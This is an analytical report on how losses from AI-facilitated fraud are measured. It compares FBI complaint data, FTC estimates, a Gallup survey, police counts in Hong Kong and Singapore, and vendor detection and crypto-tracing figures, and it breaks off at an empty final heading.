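# How much fraud involves AI: loss statistics, forecasts and disputes over attribution

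## How fraud losses are counted and what "AI-facilitated" means

AI-facilitated fraud is fraud in which the criminal used an AI system at some stage, whether or not the victim noticed. The criminal might use it to write messages, clone a relative's voice, or produce a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that imitates a real person. Government agencies, security companies and consultancies publish very different figures for this kind of fraud. People whose 2025 internet crime complaints to the FBI referred to AI reported losing $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte has forecast $40 billion in losses for the United States in 2027.

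Deloitte's figure is about 45 times the FBI's, but the two measure different things. The FBI added up losses from complaints it had already received, counting only those that referred to AI, while Deloitte projected losses for a future year. Even if both figures are sound on their own terms, it is still unclear how much money criminals take with the help of AI.

### How a fraud becomes a statistic

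Victims have to find out that they were defrauded before their losses can appear in an official total for AI fraud. A woman who sends $8,000 for bail after a phone call in what sounds like her grandson's voice will probably find out as soon as she speaks to him. The customer of a fake investment platform may believe for months that they lost the money in the market.

She then has to report it, and most victims do not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, cites an analysis of survey data in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), a report to Congress. Only 4.8% of fraud victims in the surveys said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about businesses. Most of the frauds in those surveys were small.

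If she does report, she also has to mention AI, which requires her to suspect that the voice came from software rather than a stranger doing an impression over a bad line. Finally, the agency has to label her complaint. The FBI bases the label on complainants' statements and the keywords they use, according to its reply to The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch. The label therefore reflects what the victim believed, which an investigator may never have checked.

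A loss can drop out of the count at any of these steps. An ordinary fraud can also be counted as AI-facilitated if the victim wrongly blames a voice clone.

### Four meanings of "AI fraud"

Much of the disagreement over the numbers comes from people using "AI fraud" to mean different things. It can mean that the criminal used AI, which is the sense of "AI-facilitated" above. This broad category includes both a gang that stages a video call with a fake finance director and one that asked a chatbot to fix the grammar of one email. If criminals come to use AI as routinely as office workers do, nearly all fraud will be AI-facilitated, and a huge total will be weak evidence that AI made fraud worse.

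"AI-facilitated" can also mean that the victim mentions AI. Complaint statistics count these mentions because the agency usually has only the complaint as evidence.

Some people use "AI-facilitated fraud" for fraud whose sales pitch is about AI, such as a fake "AI trading bot". This report calls that AI-themed fraud, and the seller need not use any AI. The FTC has brought several cases over such claims. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, describes actions against companies that misrepresented the power of their AI or its ability to make customers money. One of them, Air.AI, allegedly took millions from small businesses with deceptive claims about growth and earnings.

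The last meaning is that AI caused the loss. The counterfactual loss is the part that would not have occurred if the criminal had not had AI. If a fraudster sends an AI-written email to a victim who would have fallen for a hand-written one, the counterfactual loss is zero. This number probably matters most for deciding how much to spend on defences specifically against AI, but it is also the hardest to observe, because nobody sees the fraud that would have happened without AI.

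Attribution here means judging separately whether the criminal used AI and how much of the loss the AI caused. A complaint form provides some evidence of whether AI was used, but almost none of how much loss it caused.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how a recorded total relates to the true one:

R = r(qA + M)

- R is the AI-related loss that an agency records.
- A is the true loss from frauds in which the criminal used AI.
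- q is the share of A, in dollars, whose victims would mention AI if they reported.
- M is the loss from frauds that used no AI but whose victims would mention it anyway, either because they suspect AI wrongly or because the pitch was about AI.
- r is the reporting rate, the share of losses that victims report. The formula assumes the same r for both groups.

In an example with invented numbers, criminals using AI take $1 billion in a year (A), and victims who account for 20% of that money would mention AI if they reported the fraud (q). Criminals who don't use AI take another $100 million from victims who would mention it anyway (M). If victims report 10% of losses (r), the agency records 10% of ($200 million + $100 million), or $30 million, as AI-related. A third of that comes from frauds in which criminals didn't use AI.

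Suppose the criminals would have taken $700 million of the $1,000 million anyway, with human callers and hand-written messages. The counterfactual loss is then the remaining $300 million. "Losses to AI fraud" in this invented country could correctly be given as $30 million, $300 million or $1,000 million, depending on what is counted.

The agency sees only the $30 million, which very different situations can produce. The numbers below are also invented, and losses are in millions of dollars.

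| Situation | A | q | M | r | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 20% | 100 | 10% | 30 |
| Victims rarely notice AI | 4,000 | 5% | 100 | 10% | 30 |
| Most mentions of AI are mistaken or AI-themed | 20 | 50% | 290 | 10% | 30 |
| Victims become more alert to AI | 1,000 | 40% | 100 | 10% | 50 |

In the first three rows, the true loss ranges from $20 million to $4,000 million, while the recorded total stays at $30 million. Complaint totals are often called a floor, on the grounds that most victims never report and many never notice the AI. That is right unless M is very large compared with A, as in the third row, where criminals who used AI took only $20 million, less than the agency recorded.

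The last row shows how a change in reporting alone can produce a trend. The recorded total rises by two thirds because victims have become more likely to name AI, even though criminals' behavior hasn't changed. A year of news stories about voice cloning or a new question on a complaint form might have that effect.

The model is crude and has no separate term for labelling errors, so a mention of AI that the agency misses has the same effect as a lower q. The single reporting rate is also doubtful, because someone who fell for a convincing deepfake might feel less ashamed than someone who fell for a clumsy email, and so report more readily. Reporting also seems to vary with the size of the loss, which matters a great deal.

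### The FTC's totals

The usual US baseline for fraud of all kinds is the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that collects reports from consumers directly and through nearly 180 other sources. In its March 2026 testimony, the FTC put reported losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, from 3 million fraud reports. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion, about half. Imposter scams, in which the criminal poses as a bank, government office, company or relative, accounted for over $3.5 billion and more than a million reports. The FBI's complaint centre contributes reports to the database, so adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some losses twice.

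Sources differ slightly on how fast the total grew. Grant's *FTC Reports Record Fraud Losses, Warns of Bank Imposter Scams* (2026) gives a rise of approximately 27%, whereas the FTC's June 2026 release gives "about 25%". They seem to start from different estimates of 2024 losses. The FTC first put those losses at $12.5 billion, in the spring issue of its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025), and later at about $12.8 billion. The rise to $15.9 billion is 27% from the earlier figure and a little under 25% from the later one.

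The FTC sorts these losses by type of fraud, contact method, payment method and the victim's age, but not by whether the criminal used AI. The June release on imposter scams, where one might most expect voice clones, does not mention AI. In *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (2026), Novak points out that the agency's October 2026 report on older consumers has no data on AI use either, and that for now there are only anecdotes.

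Without that split, a rise in imposter losses cannot show a rise in the use of AI. Imposter scams long predate voice cloning, and many of the costliest still begin with a fake bank security alert, which needs no AI. Reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of bogus texts about overdue road tolls, according to an FTC notice in the Hays Post (2026). Some of the growth in reports may also come from wider data collection. In 2025 the FTC added about 40 sources of toll-scam reports covering 30 states, according to the summer issue of its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). The winter issue (2026) reports 70 new data sources of all kinds for the year.

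Imposter losses grew by nearly 20%, more slowly than fraud losses as a whole, which grew by about 25%. AI could still be important, because the FTC's totals would be the same if criminals had switched entirely from human-written to machine-written scripts while taking the same amount of money. The agency attributes the long-run rise largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI may have helped criminals defraud some of those people, but the totals can't show whether it did.

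### How the FTC adjusts for under-reporting

Reported losses are only part of all losses, and the FTC has tried to estimate the total by dividing the reported sum by an assumed reporting rate. If victims report 2% of losses, the total is 50 times the reported sum.

The rates come from a study of nine FTC law enforcement cases in which company records named the affected customers, so researchers could check how many had filed a report. The share was 2.0% in cases with an average loss under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. This is better evidence than asking people whether they remember complaining, but none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Losses of that size made up 93% of the dollar losses reported to the FTC in 2024, though only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost that much.

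The FTC therefore has no measured reporting rate for the losses that make up most of its total. Its high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to them anyway, while its low estimate assumes that every victim who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. For 2024, across all ages, the agency's inputs give the following results.

| Size of loss | Reported | Rate in low estimate | Low estimate | Rate in high estimate | High estimate |
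|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | about $176 billion |
| FTC's total | about $12.8 billion | | $31.3 billion | | $195.9 billion |

The rows do not add up exactly because the inputs are rounded. The two estimates differ only in their assumption about the bottom bracket, which accounts for the whole gap of about $165 billion. One report of a $100,000 loss adds $100,000 to the low estimate and about $1.5 million to the high one.

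Neither end is very believable as a best guess. Many victims are ashamed, so it is hard to believe that everyone who loses $10,000 tells the authorities. It also seems unlikely that people who lose their life savings report no more often than people who lose $2,000. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the FTC gives no central estimate and concedes that the scale of under-reporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses.

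In its October 2026 report, the FTC estimated that fraud cost people aged 60 and over between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). That range is wider than the one for 2024, which was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Both estimates also rely on assumptions about age, because many people leave it off the form. For 2024, the FTC assumed that, among losses of similar size, the missing ages followed the same pattern as the known ones. Large losses again have a big effect on the estimates. *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that losses of more than $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money lost, and that the number of these reports rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025.

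Other groups make the same kind of correction and get different totals. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses FBI data for 2024 to estimate a cost of at least $119 billion a year. This is close to the FTC's upper figure for older adults, but it covers Americans of all ages. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions estimates of more than $500 billion.

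The same correction is not enough to estimate losses from AI fraud. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by 6.7% gives about $13 billion, which is closer to Deloitte's $40 billion, but the FBI's complainants may report at a different rate from the customers in those nine cases. Even with the right rate, the division would only undo r, leaving qA + M, the losses of everyone who would mention AI, rightly or wrongly. Estimating A from that total also requires knowing how often victims notice AI and how often they wrongly believe it was used, and the FTC's reporting rates don't measure either.

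## What victims report: FBI complaints and a national survey

The $893 million figure comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects complaints of internet crime. The FBI published it in April 2026 in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them (2.2%) referred to AI. Reported losses in those complaints totaled $893,346,472, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses from all complaints.

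### What the FBI's AI label covers

IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can then add descriptors, which are labels for the tool or medium involved. The FBI defines the AI Related descriptor this way: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." That definition covers complaints about a cloned voice, a fake AI trading bot, or messages that the victim only suspects a chatbot wrote. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the investment losses under this label as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but a complaint can get the label without any confirmation that AI was used.

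The label also covers crimes other than fraud. Extortion is the second most common crime type among the AI-related complaints, with 1,764, and another 763 concern harassment or stalking. Together these complaints account for only about $4.4 million in losses, so most of the dollar total still comes from fraud.

IC3 has no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million in AI-related losses, so its data cannot yet show a trend. It did not capture the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, and PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that the FBI had never before broken out AI-related complaints in the report's 25-year history.

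The AI share varies a lot by type of crime:

| Crime type | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses | AI share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
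| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% | 2.2% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain an unauthorised transfer of money. The FBI points out that chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails for this purpose, yet only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this fraud mention AI. That low share is weak evidence about how often criminals use AI in it, because they may seldom use it or victims may not notice when they do. An accounts clerk who receives a well-written request from "the chief executive" has no particular reason to wonder whether software wrote it, whereas the victim of a fake trading platform may have seen "AI" in the advertisement.

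People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for complainants aged 17 or younger. Younger people may encounter AI in more of the crimes against them, or they may be quicker to suspect it. The older group still reported $352 million in AI-related losses, about 39% of all such losses, because their average loss was around $112,000.

### Why the average loss is so high

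The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, against $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the gap arises because investment fraud makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and its losses are very large whether or not anyone mentions AI. The averages therefore don't show that AI lets criminals take twice as much from each victim.

Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. For other types of fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. If AI-related complaints had the same share of investment fraud as they do now, but the average loss in each group matched that of all complaints, their overall average would be about $33,600. The difference in mix therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap in overall averages. The rest may be because AI makes fraud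 more profitable, or because people who lost more wrote longer complaints, which were more likely to mention AI.

Cryptocurrency is also overrepresented in AI-related losses, about 74% of which carry the cryptocurrency descriptor, compared with 54% of all losses. Fake cryptocurrency platforms are the largest single source of losses in the FBI's data, at $7.2 billion, so a group of complaints dominated by investment fraud would involve a lot of cryptocurrency with or without AI.

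These breakdowns are incomplete. The crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves out 40% of the complaints and 11% of the losses. The FBI's tables for all complaints are also incomplete, omitting 24% of complaints and 3% of losses. The missing complaints are harder to explain because, according to the FBI's notes, every complaint has one crime type, and staff can add a descriptor only after selecting that type. The split above is approximate, since some of the missing complaints could be investment frauds.

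### Is $893 million a floor?

News coverage often treats the FBI's total as a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), for example, calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI makes a related argument about investment fraud, where AI-related losses were $632 million out of a total of $8 billion or more. It takes the difference as proof that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". The difference doesn't prove that, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the remaining cases.

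The model in the previous section, R = r(qA + M), gives a better test of whether the $893 million is a minimum for AI fraud losses. It is a minimum unless M, the losses from AI-themed fraud and mistaken suspicion, is large enough to outweigh the AI losses that victims don't notice or report.

If few victims report their losses, M would have to be very large. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a national survey, found that victims had reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Suppose 20% of AI-related losses also reach IC3. Then all the victims who would mention AI, including those who never reported, lost about $4.5 billion. For the true AI loss to be under $893 million, at least $3.6 billion of that, or 80%, would have to come from frauds in which the criminal used no AI. That seems unlikely, given how cheap and common chatbots have become.

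The reporting rate for very large losses could be much higher than 20%, though, and those losses make up most of the money. If victims reported every dollar they lost, the $893 million total would be too high whenever the losses in AI-themed and mistaken complaints exceeded the losses from scams where victims failed to notice the AI. The total is probably too low, but that depends on a reporting rate that nobody has measured well.

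The 4.3% share is a different matter, because under-reporting largely cancels out of it. If victims report AI-related and other losses at the same rate, the share is too low when unnoticed AI outweighs false or AI-themed mentions, and too high when it doesn't. Two invented cases both produce 4.3%:

- Frauds in which criminals used AI account for 30% of all losses. Victims notice the AI in 14% of that money, which gives 4.2%, and mistaken or AI-themed mentions add 0.1%.
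- Such frauds account for 2% of all losses. Victims notice half of it, which gives 1%, and mistaken or AI-themed mentions add 3.3%.

The FBI's tables do not separate investment complaints about fake "AI trading" schemes from complaints about frauds in which criminals used AI. Its description of investment fraud is about the second kind, in which scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and "investment clubs" promote themselves with generated videos of celebrities and chief executives. If half of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses came from AI-themed pitches by criminals who used no AI, the remaining AI-related losses would be $577 million, or 2.8% of all losses. The half is a guess, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

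### A survey of the public

Surveys avoid part of the reporting problem because they also reach victims who never complained to anyone. The polling company Gallup carried out the largest recent US survey of this kind with the Stop Scams Alliance, which brought together the survey's funders: JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, the anti-abuse group M3AAWG, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft and Somos. Several of them have a stake in who gets blamed for scams, and Feedzai and Netcraft sell fraud protection. Gallup presents the findings as its own and published enough of its method for outsiders to check the main calculation.

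The survey covered 5,173 adults, by web and mail, in January and February 2026. They came from a probability-based panel, whose members Gallup recruits at random instead of accepting volunteers. The survey defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which leaves out most identity theft and card fraud. In all, 472 respondents said they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025, and each described only the household's most costly one.

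Gallup estimated the national loss using only scams in which the respondent was the victim. It multiplied the 5.8% of adults who said they had lost money this way by the adult population of about 267 million and the victims' mean loss of $4,371. The result is about $68 billion, more than four times the $15.9 billion that consumers reported to the FTC. It also falls within the FTC's own estimated range for 2024, $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion, which is mildly reassuring because the FTC used a very different method.

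The estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from $33 billion to $114 billion, mostly because a few large losses dominate the mean. Across all 472 households, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. Even if every household in the half with the smallest losses had lost the full $500, that half would account for less than 5% of total losses. A few more or fewer respondents with losses in the tens of thousands would change the national estimate by billions of dollars.

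The interval doesn't account for every error in the total. The total leaves out businesses, children, second scams in the same year and victims who haven't realised they are victims. It may also count people who weren't victims that year. If just 1% of the adults who lost nothing wrongly said yes, perhaps because they were thinking of a scam from 2024, they would make up about a sixth of the apparent victims.

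Victims told somebody about 79% of the scams, usually a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%). They reported only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. That rate was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses from $125 to $1,999, and 20% for larger losses. These rates are higher than the 2.0% and 6.7% that the FTC found by checking company records, possibly because some people meant to complain and later misremembered doing so. Neither Gallup nor the FTC gives a separate rate for losses of $100,000.

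### Why 12% of scams but 2.2% of complaints

Respondents to the Gallup survey said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of IC3 complaints that refer to AI. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 12% is roughly 3 or 4 points, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

Much of the difference is probably due to whether victims were asked about AI. Gallup in effect read out a list of features, including AI, and asked whether the scam had involved each one. A victim who had never thought about AI could then recall oddly phrased messages or too-perfect photographs and decide that it was probably involved. IC3 labels complaints from what people write, and someone trying to get back $30,000 may describe the bank transfer in detail without speculating about whether AI was used. In the model's terms, asking about AI raises q, because more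 people who encountered it will mention it, and likely raises M, because more people who didn't encounter it will mention it too. Gallup acknowledges that victims may find AI hard to detect, and it did not verify their answers.

The two sources also cover different events. Every scam in the Gallup results cost somebody money, while IC3's million complaints include 191,561 about phishing and spoofing, many presumably from people who lost nothing and had little to report. Investment opportunities featured in 19% of Gallup's scams, against 7% of IC3 complaints, and investment complaints are the most likely to mention AI. But giving investment fraud a 19% weight in the IC3 data raises the share mentioning AI only from 2.2% to about 2.7%.

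Taking 12% of Gallup's $68 billion estimate for all scams, or about $8 billion, is not a valid way to estimate Americans' losses to AI scams, because the 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost. If the 12% applied to individual victims, about 1.8 million adults would have lost money to AI scams. If each lost the median $500, the total would be $0.9 billion. If each lost $39,900, the average for AI-related complaints to IC3, the total would be $72 billion, which is more than Gallup's estimate for all scams. A dollar estimate would require Gallup to publish the losses of the respondents who answered yes to the AI question. There were only about 57 of them, so one or two large losses could double the result.

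The numbers also describe different groups, since the 12% includes scams on other members of the household and the $68 billion does not.

### Police counts in Hong Kong and Singapore

Police counts should be more reliable than victims' reports, because police can investigate what victims only suspect, but the counts are far smaller. Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, lists all three cases recorded up to the end of May that year. A syndicate used a face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. An employee authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a pre-recorded video conference with a fake chief financial officer. Another fake chief financial officer obtained nearly HK$4 million. The video conference case accounts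 for about 98% of the money.

The legislator had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The police list has one case from that quarter. Police also knew of 21 deepfake videos impersonating officials or celebrities, but had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result.

Later figures are just as uneven. The city's largest fraud case in the first nine months of 2025 involved HK$145 million and a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. From January to May 2026, police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). That count covers only deepfakes that police identified. It leaves out machine-written messages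 and any fake face that both the victim and the investigators believed was real, so it doesn't show that AI-facilitated fraud in Hong Kong has ended. Police don't break down blackmail cases by AI use because they consider AI a tool, not a category of crime, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply from July 2026.

Singapore doesn't count deepfake scams. In April 2024 ministers told parliament that police were not tracking them and that the number of complaints alleging voice cloning in 2023 was "not high", as Mothership (2024) reported. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) shows total scam losses falling by 17.9% in the first half of the year, to S$410.6 million, while losses to business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The brief lists "digital manipulation" among the methods behind those email frauds, alongside spoofed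 addresses and hacked accounts. Without a count, there is no way to tell whether AI contributed to the increase.

In July 2026 a Singapore legislator asked again, this time about deepfakes of public figures, businesses and government agencies. Police still did not track them. According to the minister's answer, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), a better count would be hard to produce because identifying AI-generated content typically takes a detailed forensic examination, which many investigations don't need. Even then, examiners may be unable to tell whether the criminal used AI.

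## What companies report: vendor surveys, detection counts and traces of AI tools

Companies can observe frauds that neither the victim nor the police recognise as involving AI. A bank's fraud team reviews thousands of cases, an identity-checking company inspects images of faces, and a blockchain analyst can see a scammer pay a seller of deepfake software. But many of these companies sell fraud protection, so they have a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers.

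### Surveys of professionals

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services, surveyed 319 risk and fraud professionals at financial companies, 251 in the United States and 68 in Canada. *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) reports that respondents attributed about 19% of US fraud losses and 25% of Canadian ones to AI-generated techniques. The US figure is more than four times the share in FBI complaint data, where complaints that mention AI account for 4.3% of losses.

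Some of that gap could be real. Respondents attributed only about 32% of their losses to scams. The rest includes account takeovers and synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details, and these may involve no deceived customer who could file a complaint. But the 19% is an estimate by people who often have little direct evidence. A fraud manager reviewing an account takeover sees a login and a transfer, and neither shows whether the criminal used a chatbot to write the email used to steal the password.

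The $5.47 in Randall's headline is the total cost to US financial firms of each dollar of fraud of any kind, up from $4.00 in 2021. Respondents estimated that about 81 cents of each dollar of fraud involved no AI techniques, and Randall gives no separate cost for the other 19 cents.

Survey wording can inflate a result even when everybody answers honestly. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 73% of business leaders said that cyber-enabled fraud had personally affected them or "someone in their business network" in 2025. If such fraud affected 10% of leaders a year, independently of one another, and each leader knew whether 11 others had been affected, 72% would truthfully answer yes.

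"Affected" is also vague. Of 100 companies, 60 might have encountered a deepfake somewhere, 25 might have been the target of one, and three might have lost money. Asking how many were "affected" could produce any of those numbers, but only the three companies that lost money belong in a loss estimate. The Forum also asked about cyber-enabled fraud in general, which includes many emails written without AI.

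### Where the 3,100% and 700% came from

Identity-checking companies confirm that new customers of a bank or crypto exchange are who they claim to be, usually by comparing an identity document with a selfie or short video. Their detection counts show how many suspected AI-made attempts they flag among their own customers. Two increases for 2023, of 3,100% and 700%, have been widely repeated beyond the companies that first published them.

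The larger one began with Onfido (2023), an identity-checking company, which in November 2023 announced 31 times as many deepfakes ("31X") as in 2022. Entrust, which bought Onfido the next year, correctly gives this as a 3,000% increase on its page for the *Identity Fraud Report 2024*. Deloitte's *Digital fraud*, a brochure for its fraud services, cites Onfido for a 3,100% increase, which would mean 32 times as many.

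Deloitte also changed what the number describes, which matters more than the extra 100 points. Onfido had counted deepfakes in its identity checks, and its announcement concerned faces and documents. Deloitte applied the increase to fraud attempts using generative AI in general, "including deepfake voice and video".

The 700% figure comes from another identity-checking company, Sumsub (2024), which published it when launching a deepfake detection product. It applies only to financial technology (fintech) companies, where Sumsub found about eight deepfakes in 2023 for every one in 2022. Sumsub's *Global Deepfake Incidents Surge Tenfold from 2022 to 2023* (2023) reports a tenfold increase across all industries. Cryptocurrency companies accounted for 88% of the 2023 cases and fintech for 8%.

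### Why a count can rise so fast

Both increases started from a small base. Onfido's announcement doesn't give the number of deepfakes for either year, but it reports that the average rate of biometric fraud, meaning attempts to fool the face check, was double the 2022 level. If both comparisons use the same basis, deepfakes made up at most about 6% of biometric fraud in 2022, because with any larger share, 31 times as many deepfakes would exceed the doubled total.

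Sumsub's later figures are consistent with this. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Sumsub found a fourfold increase in deepfakes in 2024, after which they still made up only 7% of identity fraud attempts, compared with 50% for forged documents. Combined with the earlier tenfold increase, that is a 40-fold rise over two years, so deepfakes were under 1% of attempts in 2022 unless total attempts grew more than fivefold. Yet Sumsub had put "AI-powered fraud" first in its list of the top five types for 2023, so either that list didn't rank types by volume or the categories changed.

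A detection count is also the product of the number of checks the company runs, the share of them that involve a deepfake and the share of those deepfakes the company catches. The count rises tenfold if the number of checks and the deepfake share both double and the detector catches 2.5 times as large a share as before, even though criminals have only doubled their rate of use. New customers can also change the deepfake share. An identity-checking company that signs a large crypto exchange will probably see many more deepfakes, given how heavily Sumsub's cases cluster in that industry. Onfido says it normalised its data by client and industry, which should reduce this problem. Sumsub mentions no such adjustment in its method note.

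Better detectors probably mattered in both cases. Sumsub found 10% more deepfakes in the first quarter of 2023 than in all of 2022, and then made major updates to its detection system, according to FF News' *Sumsub launches advanced deepfakes detector*. At the first-quarter pace, the 2023 total would have been 4.4 times that of 2022. For it to reach ten times, the later quarters had to average about 2.7 times the first. The upgrade can't explain the first-quarter increase, which came before it, but it may explain much of the later growth.

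Onfido said its new Fraud Lab had helped improve its biometric fraud detection rates ninefold in six months. If that means it caught nine times as large a share of deepfakes, and the whole improvement fell between the two periods it compared, actual deepfake attempts rose about 3.4 times rather than 31 times. This is the extreme case because the improvement may have come late in the year or applied mostly to other kinds of fake.

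### What the companies see that victims don't

Unlike complaint totals, detection counts don't depend on a victim noticing the fraud, which is the best argument for using them. An identity-checking company can flag a synthetic face that would have fooled everyone involved. It can also detect attempts with no individual victim, such as an application for an account in the name of someone who doesn't exist. If criminals are moving to deepfakes, these companies may well be the first to notice.

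Detection counts are useful as an early warning, but they can't be converted into losses. Suppose criminals make 1,000 deepfake attempts every year and a company's detector improves from catching 10% of them to catching 90%. The company's count rises from 100 to 900, an 800% increase, but the attempts that get through fall from 900 to 100, so losses probably fall too.

Attempts that a detector flags usually fail, and one criminal can make many of them. The rate in the title of Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024) works out to about 105,000 attacks a year. To estimate losses from it, Entrust would need to know how many other attempts succeeded and how much each one earned, but its detector missed those attempts.

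### Signs of AI in the messages

Researchers can also look for AI-written text in fraudulent emails. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-written share of malicious emails had doubled by mid-to-late 2024. The size of the share is harder to establish than the increase, because AI-text detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing.

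An invented example shows how much detector errors can matter. AI wrote 200 of 10,000 phishing emails, or 2%. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which gives 160 correct flags and 490 false ones. Researchers using this detector would report that AI wrote 6.5% of the emails, and about three quarters of the emails they attributed to AI would not be AI-written.

Two companies can also honestly report very different shares of AI-written email for the same month because they study different emails or count them differently. If AI-written messages get past spam filters twice as often as others and make up 2% of all mail, a company that studies only delivered mail will find nearly 4%, even with a perfect detector. Companies may disagree on whether a human-written email counts when a chatbot corrected its spelling.

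### Payments to AI vendors

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has more direct evidence. It identified scams whose wallets had paid Chinese vendors of face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models, and compared their revenue with that of other crypto scams. Burns Koven (2026), the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented the results to a US Senate committee in January 2026 in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*.

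| Measure | Scams with a visible payment to an AI vendor | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

AI-linked scams and other scams differ by about the same factor in daily revenue and daily transfers, so the AI-linked ones seem to collect more payments, not larger ones. The comparison is rough because one row is a median and the other an average. Either a chatbot that lets each worker handle more victims or a larger workforce could produce that pattern.

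Burns Koven takes the figures as a sign that AI makes scams more efficient. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further and describes "the same operation reaching more people". But Chainalysis compared different operations, not the same operation with and without AI, and large operations may simply buy more tools.

The rest of the testimony makes that explanation look likely. By similar comparisons, scams that use phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Serious organisations probably buy kits, accounts and AI tools, while small-time scammers buy none of them. That is more plausible than a phishing kit multiplying a scammer's income by 688. Large operations also make more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot one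 to an AI vendor.

Differences in the size of operations alone could produce the 4.5-fold gap. In a hypothetical example, 100 large operations take $5 million each and 900 small ones take $500,000 each. AI tools add nothing to anyone's revenue, but 60% of the large operations and 5% of the small ones buy them. The buyers then average about $3.1 million and the others about $0.7 million, a ratio of 4.4.

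The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Burns Koven points out that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase. The "other scams" therefore include AI users, which would hide part of any increase in revenue from AI. A better test would follow each operation before and after its first AI purchase, or compare operations that were the same size beforehand.

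INTERPOL's similar figure adds no support because it comes from Chainalysis, which the footnote cites. INTERPOL's assessment describes AI-enabled fraud as an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than other financial fraud. But Chainalysis had measured revenue, without subtracting what the operations spent on staff and tools, and had looked only at crypto scams. In the accompanying press release, INTERPOL (2026) lists the 4.5 figure as a key finding and doesn't mention Chainalysis or cryptocurrency.

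### What scam workers say

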